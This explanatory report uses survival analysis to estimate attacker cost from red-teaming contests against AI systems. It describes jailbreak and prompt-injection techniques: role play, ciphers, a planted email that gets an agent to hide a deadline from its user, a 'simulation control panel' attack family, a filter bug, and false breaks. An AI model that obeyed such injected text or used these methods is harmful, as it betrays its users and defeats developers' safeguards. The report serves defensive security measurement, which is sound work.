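# Estimating real attacker cost from time-limited attack competitions

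## What does an attack competition measure, and what is attacker cost?

In an attack competition, many people try to break the safeguards of an AI system under set rules, usually for prizes. AI companies and government institutes sponsor these competitions because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to each target, so a fixed list of test prompts becomes outdated. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives this reason for holding competitions.

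A contest counts attempts and breaks, where a break is an attempt that the judge accepts as a success. But sponsors usually want to know the attacker cost, which is the total time, money and skill that a specified attacker needs to reach a specified goal.

### Safeguards and the ways around them

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop its system from giving help the developer does not want it to give. They include training the model to refuse and adding separate filters that screen requests and answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a restaurant's chatbot might be told to keep the soup recipe secret. It refuses when a customer asks for the recipe, but when the customer asks for a scene in which a retiring cook reads the recipe aloud to an apprentice, it writes the scene and includes the recipe. Gray Swan, a security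 company that runs a contest platform called the Arena, lists this kind of role play among the standard tricks.

A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. The cook scene would qualify if it also worked for the bread and the sauces with only the name of the dish changed. "Most" needs a numerical threshold, which affects every cost estimate built on it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

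AI agents are models that can use tools such as a mailbox or a web browser. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent acts against its own user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an email example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. One message in the inbox, disguised as marketing, contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

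### How a competition runs

The organiser chooses the target models, writes the scenarios, and decides what counts as a break. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, for which the organisers wrote 44 scenarios for agents built on 22 models. Each scenario had simulated tools, a harmful goal and criteria for success, and the organisers released new scenarios each week. The contest Dziemian and colleagues analysed was smaller, with 13 models and 41 scenarios over three weeks. Its organisers gave every model a random false name for each participant, so that nobody could favour or avoid a particular company's product.

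Judging is mostly automatic. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including that the reply gave no hint of the attack. Most scenarios required an attack to pass both checks. In those scenarios, an injection failed if the agent carried out the harmful action but hinted at the attack in its reply, even though that result would have satisfied a real attacker who did not care about discovery. For the 2025 contest, experts from the British and American AI institutes heard appeals against the automatic judge, according to the official rules, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*.

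Those rules also set out $171,800 in prizes, and the way the organisers split the money shaped what entrants did. Half of it, $86,000, went to leaderboards that ranked people by number of breaks. Another $45,000 was shared in proportion to breaks, so in the organisers' own example, 3,000 breaks in a $15,000 pool would make each one worth $5. The first person to break a given model on every target behaviour of a wave earned a $300 bounty. Only one break per person, model and behaviour counted, so an entrant who wanted money had good reason to collect easy breaks across many targets and little reason to spend a week on the hardest one. This incentive may matter less than it seems, since Dziemian and colleagues found that most models in the later contest drew a similar number of people, between 130 and 160, though that count doesn't show how long each person stayed.

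Prize pools vary widely. Gray Swan's *def con 33* contest offered four prizes of $250, while the relaunched Arena offers $300,000 (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). Entry is usually open. Gray Swan admits adults from all but five countries, and CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) invited "anyone who can type". Some events call for particular skills. Gray Swan's six-week *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) asked entrants to hack into computer networks through coding agents, and ordinary hacking experience mattered as much as knowledge of AI.

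Competitions tend to limit attempts indirectly. Gray Swan bans scripts and bots and requires people to write every attack by hand, which caps the number of attempts at what a person can type before the closing date. Failed attempts often carry no penalty. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, does not penalize them and uses the success rate only to break ties.

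### Success per attempt, successful entrants, and effort to a first break

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of breaks divided by the number of attempts. The share of entrants who succeed is the number of people with at least one break divided by the number who tried. Effort to a first break is the number of attempts or hours that somebody starting with nothing needs to get one break. People often mistake one of these measures for another.

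The attack success rate (ASR) can differ widely from the share of entrants who succeed. Suppose 100 entrants each make 50 attempts against one model, for 5,000 attempts in total. Only ten entrants break the model, each for the first time on their 30th attempt. They then reuse the trick in other scenarios, and the contest ends with 150 breaks. The ASR is 150/5,000, or 3%, but 10% of entrants succeeded.

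Counting only attempts up to and including each entrant's first break, the ten successful entrants used 300 attempts and the other ninety used 4,500 without a break. That makes 4,800 attempts for ten first breaks, or 480 each, which is more than fourteen times the 33 or so (1/0.03) that one would estimate from the 3% ASR alone. The estimate is too low because the ASR mixes a few hard discoveries with many easy repeats. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance, about 78% of entrants (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) would have had a break by their 50th attempt, but only 10% did.

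The denominator needs checking too. Dziemian and colleagues distinguish chats, in which a participant tries an attack and sees the agent's response, from submissions, in which the participant asks for a verdict. Their 8,648 breaks come to 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions, and they report the ASR per chat. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides by user sessions, and also reports the share of target behaviours that at least one participant broke, which was 100% for every model. The headline rates of the two contests therefore measure different quantities and aren't directly comparable.

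### The parts of attacker cost

Attacker cost has three parts: finding an attack, checking that it is reliable, and using it. A contest mostly measures the first. A single accepted break can be luck because model outputs are partly random, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks on the same models, many did not work reliably. This matters little to someone who only wants an answer from a chatbot, since an attack that works half the time takes two tries on average. But for an attacker who can plant only one email in one inbox and never sees the result, ensuring reliability may account for most of the cost.

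Finding and checking happen once, while using happens every time. Write D for the cost of discovery, V for the cost of verification and U for the cost of each use. The total for n uses is then

C(n) = D + V + nU,

and the average cost per use is (D + V)/n + U. Take made-up figures of $10,000 for discovery, $1,000 for checking and $2 per use. One use costs $11,002. A thousand uses cost $13,000, or $13 each. Both figures describe the same attack on the same system, and a defender who hears only one of them could reach the wrong decision.

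The person who discovers an attack need not be the person who uses it. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter on computer security, points out that designing an attack can take expensive expertise or secret information, but once the attack exists, its maker can package it so that virtually anyone can launch it. For someone who buys or copies the attack, D shrinks to the price of the package. But Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do worse because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they took the underlying mechanisms from public sources and built fresh versions. An attacker who must do the same incurs a new, smaller discovery cost after each patch.

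Simple cost formulas can hide the effect of one discovery producing many successes. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on automated attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, defines the cost of a successful jailbreak as the average budget spent per harmful behaviour divided by the share of behaviours broken. If an attacker spends 20 attempts on each behaviour and breaks a quarter of them, the cost is 80 attempts per success. The formula correctly counts the attempts spent on behaviours the attacker failed to break. But it treats each success as separate, so it cannot show how the cost changes when the attacker reuses a discovery.

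These quantities are defined only once we specify who the attacker is and what they want. Schneider advises deciding on the threats before designing any defence, and lists ten kinds, from people who enter a system by accident to nation-states. More money, talent and time generally make an attacker more dangerous, though he thinks motivation can substitute for funding. The goal matters as much, since getting one soup recipe out of the restaurant's chatbot is a different task from getting the whole cookbook every week without the owner noticing.

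A contest's rules define the attacker and the goal, often implicitly. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to trigger. A real attacker would first have to find this out, and the contest does not measure that work. But participants had a single turn and, unlike some real attackers, could not adjust to the agent's response partway through.

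### Work factor

Older branches of security have a name for the quantity that sponsors are after. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines a work factor as the effort or time a potential intruder can expect to spend on penetrating a system, or defeating one countermeasure, "when using specified amounts of expertise and resources". In cryptography the work factor is the computing power and time needed to break a cipher, and there it can be very precise. By NIST's definition, a system has a security strength of S bits if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations. (NIST is the US standards institute.)

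The work factor of a password depends on the attacker's equipment. The classic illustration comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, and is reproduced in the lecture slides of Levchenko (2017), *CSE 127*. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. An intruder typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need about 26 days to try them all, so such a password might be adequate. A machine that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second.

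Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that the idea fails for many protections, because an intruder cannot defeat them by working through a list. The intruder must instead wait for a fault or search for a mistake in how the system was built, and they wrote that the length of such a search is very hard to estimate reliably. Jailbreaking is mostly this kind of search, because nobody can list every prompt that might work. Timm and colleagues partly address this by combining 67 known techniques into more than 100 million possible attacks and sampling from them. This gives the search a definite size, but it covers only techniques that people already know.

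A success rate at a fixed budget does not measure work factor, even in a careful test. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) describes two hypothetical models that each receive a request for a defamatory article. One complies on the first try and the other on the tenth. With a budget of ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both, so it does not show the tenfold difference in effort.

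Let R(b) be the chance that an attacker with budget b succeeds. A contest estimates R at roughly one value of b. The work factor is the smallest b at which R(b) reaches some chosen level, such as 50%. To estimate the work factor from a contest result, an analyst needs to know or assume the shape of the whole curve. This is hardest when no attack succeeds, because the model might have failed on the next attempt or withstood a million more.

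### The three budgets a contest fixes

Time is the most visible of them. If nobody breaks a model before the contest closes, the result is a censored observation, meaning that the time to a break is longer than the contest by an unknown amount. Treating the model as unbreakable overstates its robustness, because a determined attacker would keep going after the deadline. A break on the third day of a large contest may also have taken far more than three days of labour, because many people work at once. Almost 2,000 people took part in the month-long contest of 2025, and if each had put in five hours, the total would have been almost 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

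A limit on attempts hides rare failures of the defense. If an attack works once in 100,000 tries, people typing by hand will probably miss it, but an attacker with a script and many accounts may find it, so the contest would overestimate attacker cost. Contests also make each attempt easier and less risky, which biases the estimate the other way. Entrants get instant verdicts and lose nothing by failing, whereas a real attacker may have to judge the results alone and may lose the account after a few suspicious requests.

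Of the limits on an attacker, skill is the one organisers control least, because entrants are whoever the prize and publicity attract. If the best attackers have better-paid work elsewhere, the contest overstates what a well-funded team would have to spend. A contest that does attract them can understate the cost for an ordinary criminal working alone. Rules against sharing also distort the estimate. Gray Swan made entrants keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after the 2025 contest ended, so each had to find attacks separately, while attackers outside a contest can pool what they know or buy it.

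## What have the large competitions found?

In the large competitions with public results, entrants broke every target except an early Anthropic filter system, which also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. It is harder to tell how much work those breaks took, because organisers publish the number of attempts but rarely the hours spent. The table covers four competitions, one of which had two separate tests.

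| Competition | Entrants | Duration | Prizes | Attempts | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge of Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 30 days | $171,800 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 |
| Indirect prompt injection contest, published in 2026 | 464 | 3 weeks | $40,000 | 271,588 | 8,648 |
| Anthropic's bug bounty on a prototype | 183 active | about 2 months | $95,000 paid | no total; 113 reports | no universal jailbreak |
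| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | 339 | 7 days | $55,000 paid | over 300,000 | 4 entrants passed all levels, 1 with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's IPI Black, October to November 2026 | no figure | about 2 weeks | $300,000 | no figure | no figure |

### The 2025 agent challenge

In the challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, every model failed on every target behaviour, but attacks succeeded more often against some models than others. Gray Swan (2025) lists the breaks and chats for each model. The lowest rate was 1.47%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on (1,613 breaks in 110,089 chats), and the highest was 6.49%, for Llama 3.3 70B (4,951 in 76,228). Across all the listed models, there were 62,137 breaks in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%.

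*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the academic paper on the contest, also gives an overall success rate of 12.7%. This combines 5.7% for direct attacks, which entrants typed into the chat, with 27.1% for indirect prompt injections. These can't be rates per chat, because the overall rate per chat was 3.5%, which is lower than both. They may be breaks per judged submission, since the 2026 contest had a similar gap between its rates per chat and per submission. Reading 12.7% as the chance of success per chat would underestimate the number of chats per break almost fourfold.

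A model's rate may also have depended on when it joined. OpenAI's o3 was added late, received only 13,958 chats and finished with a rate of 2.50%. The paper warns that the late start may have inflated this figure, presumably because entrants already had attacks that worked on other models. People attacking a newly released product have the same advantage.

Five entrants tied at 924 breaks. Repeat breaks did not count, and breaking 21 models on all 44 behaviours would give a score of 924, so this appears to be the effective maximum. Gray Swan ranked the five by speed, which means it must know when some very skilled people finished breaking almost everything on offer. Those times would be valuable for a cost estimate, but Gray Swan published only the ranking.

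The paper's results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts come from an experiment after the contest. The organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge, kept 4,700 (up to five for each combination of model and behaviour), and replayed them against 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attempts, most models failed on nearly all of them, and the remaining gaps mostly closed by 100.

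These numbers apply to an attacker who already has the collection. It holds about 107 attacks per behaviour (4,700/44), so 100 attempts use nearly all of them. For a model that took part in the contest, about five of those 107 had already broken that model on that behaviour, so a success rate near 100% is unsurprising. The replays on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are more informative, because neither model was in the contest and the attacks worked well on both. An attacker who bought or stole such a collection could have skipped most of the discovery work even against these two models. The organisers put the computing cost of their replay experiments at roughly $1,000.

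Some attacks needed almost no adaptation. One template had a slot for the harmful request, and sending it once with the request filled in worked for 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Some of the 62,000 breaks were false. One behaviour required the agent to speak French, which its instructions forbade, and an entrant passed by having it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. Another required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin. An entrant told it that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, so that a tenfold price seemed legal. The paper gives such examples but does not estimate how common they were. Every false break makes a model look easier to attack than it is.

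### The indirect prompt injection contest

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed produced a wider spread of attack success rates (ASRs). Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% over about 19,600. Entrants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios counted in the final results, but Opus in only 13.

Nobody broke Opus in the other 24 scenarios, so these are censored observations. If entrants spread their attempts evenly, each scenario got around 320 before the contest closed. The 0.5% success rate averages these scenarios with the ones in which Opus sometimes failed, so it is probably much too optimistic for an attacker who needs to break a particular one of the 24.

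The targets also had fewer protections than most products. The organisers asked vendors to turn off their usual filters, and ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning. Reasoning may help a little, because when the organisers later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. A real product with its filters running should therefore take more effort to attack than the contest results suggest, although nobody measured how much more.

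Most attacks had to pass both judges, which greatly reduced the number counted as successful. To pass the second, the agent's reply had to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion. The organisers based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this data. Attacks triggered the harmful action in about 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the overall success rate of 8.5%. For Opus, only 23.7% of the attacks that triggered the harmful action passed the check on the reply, so its overall success rate of 0.5% implies that attacks triggered the action in about 2% of attempts.

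So an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered would need roughly a quarter as many attempts against Opus as the headline rate implies, and about half as many against Gemini. The true reduction is probably larger, because entrants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit and had little reason to submit an attack that the reply revealed.

### Why breaks grew in step with attempts

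Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's total breaks against its total attempts and got roughly straight lines. The lines would have flattened if entrants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, or curved upwards if the crowd had been getting steadily better. A constant rate makes the results easier to project forward, and it suggests that the contest ended well before the attacks ran out.

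But each line combines attempts by many people on many scenarios, so it mixes new discoveries with repeats, as the overall ASR does. The plots show signs of this mixing. The lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and SecAlign 70B steepen between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because people found effective strategies and reused them. The lines for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 bend sharply when widely usable templates appear.

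The rules also helped keep the lines straight. New scenarios introduced partway through renewed the supply of easy breaks. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an old attack with one word changed counted as a new attempt and, if it worked, as a new break. A sponsor could use the slope to predict fairly well how many breaks the same crowd would find in another 10,000 attempts, but the slope is a poor predictor of how long one newcomer would take to find a first break.

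Reusing a successful attack helped far more than knowing general techniques. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all based on telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also sorted all attempts into 27 broad strategies, such as inserting fake reasoning or claiming an emergency. The best strategy succeeded 4.3% of the time and the worst 1.6%, against an average of 3.2%. A list of strategies would therefore have helped an attacker little, and most of the value seems to lie in the exact wording. The typical attempt used about four strategies at once, though, which makes their individual effects harder to separate.

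### Which attacks carried over to other models

After the contest, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Of the 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on weaker models. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. CAISI's account also highlights that attacks transfer more readily from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse, and the 2025 agent challenge had shown the same pattern.

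Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome thorough safety training exploits a basic weakness in how most models follow instructions. Weaker models are also vulnerable to simpler attacks that stronger ones resist.

Selection alone could produce much of this pattern. An attack strong enough to break the hardest model will usually break easier ones, whatever makes it strong. The data may also exaggerate the pattern. The Opus attacks come from the minority of scenarios in which anybody broke Opus, and those scenarios may be easier on every model. Entrants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next during the contest, so some Opus attacks may have started out on other models. Separating these explanations would require a comparison within the same scenarios.

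Whatever the cause, the pattern affects attacker cost. An attacker would like to practise on a downloadable model, with unlimited attempts and no account to lose, but that practice would have been almost useless against Opus. The attacker has to search for attacks on the strong model itself, or on one nearly as strong, where the vendor can watch for repeated failures and ban the account. For a weaker model, a cost estimate based only on attacks developed against it will be too high if attacks that beat stronger models are circulating.

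Collections of attacks also seem to become less effective against newer models. Of the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late for the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the difference arises because entrants originally found 344 of the attacks by targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Anthropic's bug bounty

Anthropic's tests had a narrower goal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that guard a model against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution.

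The first test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, which Anthropic ran with the specialist company HackerOne. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Anthropic counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Entrants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers they got. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions, which is stricter than the 75% threshold in FAR.AI's leaderboard.

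None of the 113 reports did so. Nine answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no entrant answered more than six across all their reports. Entrants qualified for payment at half the detail and earned nothing more for going further, so the full-detail results may understate what they could have done.

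One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. It worked because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the filter flagged the answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, since the filter had made the right decision. That is fair in a test of the filter, but an estimate of attacker cost should include it, because a real attacker would use the error. Other high scores meant less than they seemed to, because some entrants reworded a harmful question into a harmless one, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain many of the details the grader was looking for.

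Sharma and colleagues estimate that the entrants worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. In their summary they give the cautious end of that range, "over 3,000 hours". They divided time into equal blocks and counted an entrant as working during any block in which they sent a query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 entrants had reported in a survey. People may overstate their hours in surveys, so the estimate could be too high. The estimated total is about 26 hours per active entrant, or roughly three working days, which is a modest effort for a determined attacker.

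The prototype was far from deployable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, and was expensive to run. A filter that blocks so many ordinary requests will also block many attacks, so we can infer little from the bounty result about a filter that customers would tolerate. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. This version stopped over 95% of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but nobody was adjusting those attacks in response to the filters.

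### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that announced the competition and later gave its results, reports 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

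One of the four, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another's jailbreak borderline universal because it involved feeding the model parts of one answer and reworking the attack for some of the other questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. Successful methods included ciphers, role play, and replacing a chemical's name with an innocent word such as "water".

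The 3,700 hours include time spent by people who gave up early or were still far from success, and any work done after the winning team had finished, so dividing the total by the one universal jailbreak does not measure the effort it took. Nobody has published the winning team's own hours. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It announced these prizes on 5 February, after the first two days, so money was at stake for only about three of the five days of resistance.

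The reported number of participants may also be too low. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, the same number it gives for all participants. Either nobody failed that level or, more likely, the count leaves out those who did. If it leaves them out, dividing by 339 would overstate the share of entrants who succeeded.

The demo differed from a deployed product in ways that Anthropic says made attacks easier. An automatic grader told entrants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and patch weaknesses as they appeared. Both differences make the demo understate attacker cost. The announcement doesn't give the demo system's refusal rate, so it is hard to tell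 how close the system was to being fit for customers.

The bounty's prototype, which went 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak, may have been stronger than the system in the demo, given how much it refused. But for most of the bounty, entrants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more, while people in the demo could query the grader repeatedly. The bounty also set ten questions, while the demo set eight on a narrower subject. It is impossible to tell from the two totals how much each difference mattered.

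Anthropic continued to pay for attacks on later versions. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor system. HackerOne also supported human attacks on that system, and UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI attacked various versions of it.

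### The relaunched Arena

Gray Swan reopened its contest platform on 20 October 2026 with a competition called Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Black. The $300,000 in prizes came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reported that new scenarios would appear weekly until 2 November. Gray Swan had apparently not published any results by early December.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, covers a competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. Break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so current models can still differ almost fortyfold. These rates can't be compared with those of earlier contests to show a trend, because the tasks and entrants changed.

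The tracker also lists 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 (26%) had at least one break, but it is unclear which contest or contests these totals cover. It counts each user message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation would be ten attempts, whereas the 2025 challenge might have recorded it as one chat.

The best available source on how long it takes to break a model in the Arena is the recollection of Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive. He told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, entrants often broke open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours of attempts, but clever entrants could usually break them within about a day. These figures are rough, concern chatbots that are now two years old, and seem to describe elapsed time rather than hours of labour.

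Fredrikson says models have since become substantially more robust. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, because the attacker may have to plant text on a website or images in a forum. As a result, he says, fewer people are both able and willing to do the work. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but only because Gray Swan worked to keep people interested.

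A contest that loses its best entrants will overstate attacker cost. Some of the best may already have moved to the private contests Gray Swan runs for AI companies, where participants sign non-disclosure agreements. However, a real shortage of skill would also raise what a criminal has to pay to hire it. Gray Swan sells testing by skilled people, so it has a commercial reason to describe them as scarce. Fredrikson himself thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, which suggests the shortage could ease quickly if the pay were good enough.

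### What the organisers published

To estimate attacker cost, an analyst would want to know how many hours each person worked, including those who gave up. The analyst would also need each person's failed attempts and the time of their first break on each target, to separate the search for an attack from its later reuse. No competition has published all of this.

| Competition | Hours per person | Failed attempts | Time of first break |
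|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, 2025 | no | totals per model | no |
| Indirect prompt injection contest | no | totals per model | roughly, in attempts, from the plotted lines |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | estimated total only | failed reports, but not queries | no universal jailbreak to time |
| Anthropic's public demo | approximate total only | total chats, and how many people passed each level | day six or seven, for passing all levels |
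| IPI Black | no | no | no |

Anthropic's two tests come closest to estimating attacker cost because they include a figure for labour. The averages, about 26 hours per person in the bounty and 11 in the demo, could still combine a few people who worked for weeks with many who left after an evening. The two Gray Swan contests with full reports have far more detailed counts of attempts, but converting those counts into hours requires guessing how long an attempt takes. Entrants in Anthropic's demo made about 80 chats an hour, while someone carefully composing a poisoned email might manage only a few.

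Much of the missing information is probably in the organisers' logs. Gray Swan gave UK AISI and CAISI the full data from the indirect prompt injection contest, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models. The public release contained the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they did not work on any closed model. Withholding the text of the other attacks makes sense, but publishing a list of anonymous entrants with their hours and first-break times would help attackers very little.

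## How can hours without a break be turned into an expected time to break?

Even if an organiser published how long each entrant worked and when each one first broke the target, most of the records would be censored observations. Most entrants never succeed, and all we know about them is that a break would have taken longer than they stayed. Survival analysis was developed for this kind of data. Doctors use it when a trial ends with most patients still alive, and engineers use it when a test ends before most parts fail. It also works for attackers.

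### Survival curves and hazard rates

The survival curve S(t) is the share of attackers who would still have no break after t hours of work. The hazard rate is the chance of a first break in the next hour, given none so far. S(t) is the product of one minus the hazard for each of the first t hours. If the hazard is 10% every hour, the share without a break after three hours is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%.

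A small example shows how to draw the curve from contest records. Ana breaks the model after 2 hours and Carl after 8. Ben gives up after 5 hours, and Dina and Emil are still trying when the contest closes after 15. At hour 2, one of five people succeeds, so the curve drops to 80%. At hour 8, only Carl, Dina and Emil are still working and one of the three succeeds, so it drops to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. Ben counts at hour 2 but not at hour 8, so the method uses the hours he worked without guessing what he would have done later. This is called a Kaplan–Meier curve. Dividing two successes by five entrants would leave 60% without a break, but that wrongly treats Ben as if he had tried for all 15 hours.

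*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies such curves to AI agents, counting the steps until an agent ends an episode and treating episodes still running at step 20 as censored. It also reports the area under the curve up to the limit, which is the average time until the event or the limit, whichever comes first. For the tiny contest, this average is 10.5 hours. Calculating it requires no assumption about hour 16, so a sponsor cannot use it to estimate what a more patient attacker would achieve.

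### Why averaging the successful times goes wrong

Ana and Carl, the two entrants who succeeded, took 5 hours on average, but that average leaves out the hours of the three who failed. Together, the five entrants worked 45 hours for two breaks, or 22.5 hours per break.

The error grows when breaks are rare, because no successful time can exceed the length of the contest. If 200 people each spend up to 15 hours on a system that takes 1,000 hours to break on average, about three will succeed, at roughly random moments, so their times will average about 7.5 hours. If the system takes 10,000 hours, successes will be ten times rarer, but their times will still average about 7.5 hours. The average therefore depends on the length of the contest and hardly at all on the strength of the system.

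Cunningham and colleagues report that entrants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the filters that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The finder reported 30 hours of work. Averaging only the successful attempts therefore gives 30 hours per break, while dividing all entrants' hours by the number of breaks gives 1,736, about 58 times as much.

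Ranking systems by how long successful attackers took can also put them in the wrong order. The only universal jailbreak of an earlier version took 100 hours, which makes it look stronger than the later version, which was broken after 30. But entrants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the earlier version, and one in 198,000 attempts on the later version. These counts are too small to prove that the later version is stronger, but they take failed attempts into account, and the hours do not.

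### The estimate with a constant hazard

In the simplest model, the hazard λ is the same for every entrant and every hour. Then S(t) = e^(−λt), and the mean time to a break is 1/λ. Half of all attackers succeed by 0.69 times the mean, and 63% by the mean.

To estimate λ, let d be the number of entrants who succeed and H the total hours that everyone worked, stopping each person's clock at the first break. Someone who succeeds after t hours contributes λe^(−λt) to the probability of the data, and someone who stops after t hours without a break contributes e^(−λt). Multiplying the contributions of all entrants gives

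L(λ) = λ^d × e^(−λH).

The log-likelihood has derivative d/λ − H, and the value of λ that makes the data most probable sets this to zero. The estimated hazard is therefore d/H, the number of breaks divided by total hours, and the estimated mean time to a break is H/d.

For the Sonnet 4.5 filters, this estimate is the 1,736 hours above. A single break is very weak evidence, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

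### When nobody succeeds

With no breaks, the estimated hazard is zero and the estimated time is infinite, which is no use to anyone. We can still ask how high the hazard could be before a contest without breaks would be surprising. The chance of no break in H hours is e^(−λH). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/H ≈ 3/H.

By the rule of three, with 95% confidence, the hazard is at most 3/H and the mean time to a break is at least H/3.

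NASA (2023) gives the same formula for electronic parts that all survive a test. In one of its examples, 231 parts each run for 1,000 hours, so by the rule of three their mean life is at least 77,000 hours. This assumes that the parts don't wear out, since the test would have had the same result even if they all failed at 5,000 hours.

The 95% means that if the true mean were below H/3, fewer than one contest in twenty would end without a break, not that there is a 95% chance the true mean is at least H/3. The rule also gives no upper limit, so the result is compatible with a system that nobody can break. Timm and colleagues allow for this by stating their lower bounds on cost for the case in which a universal jailbreak exists.

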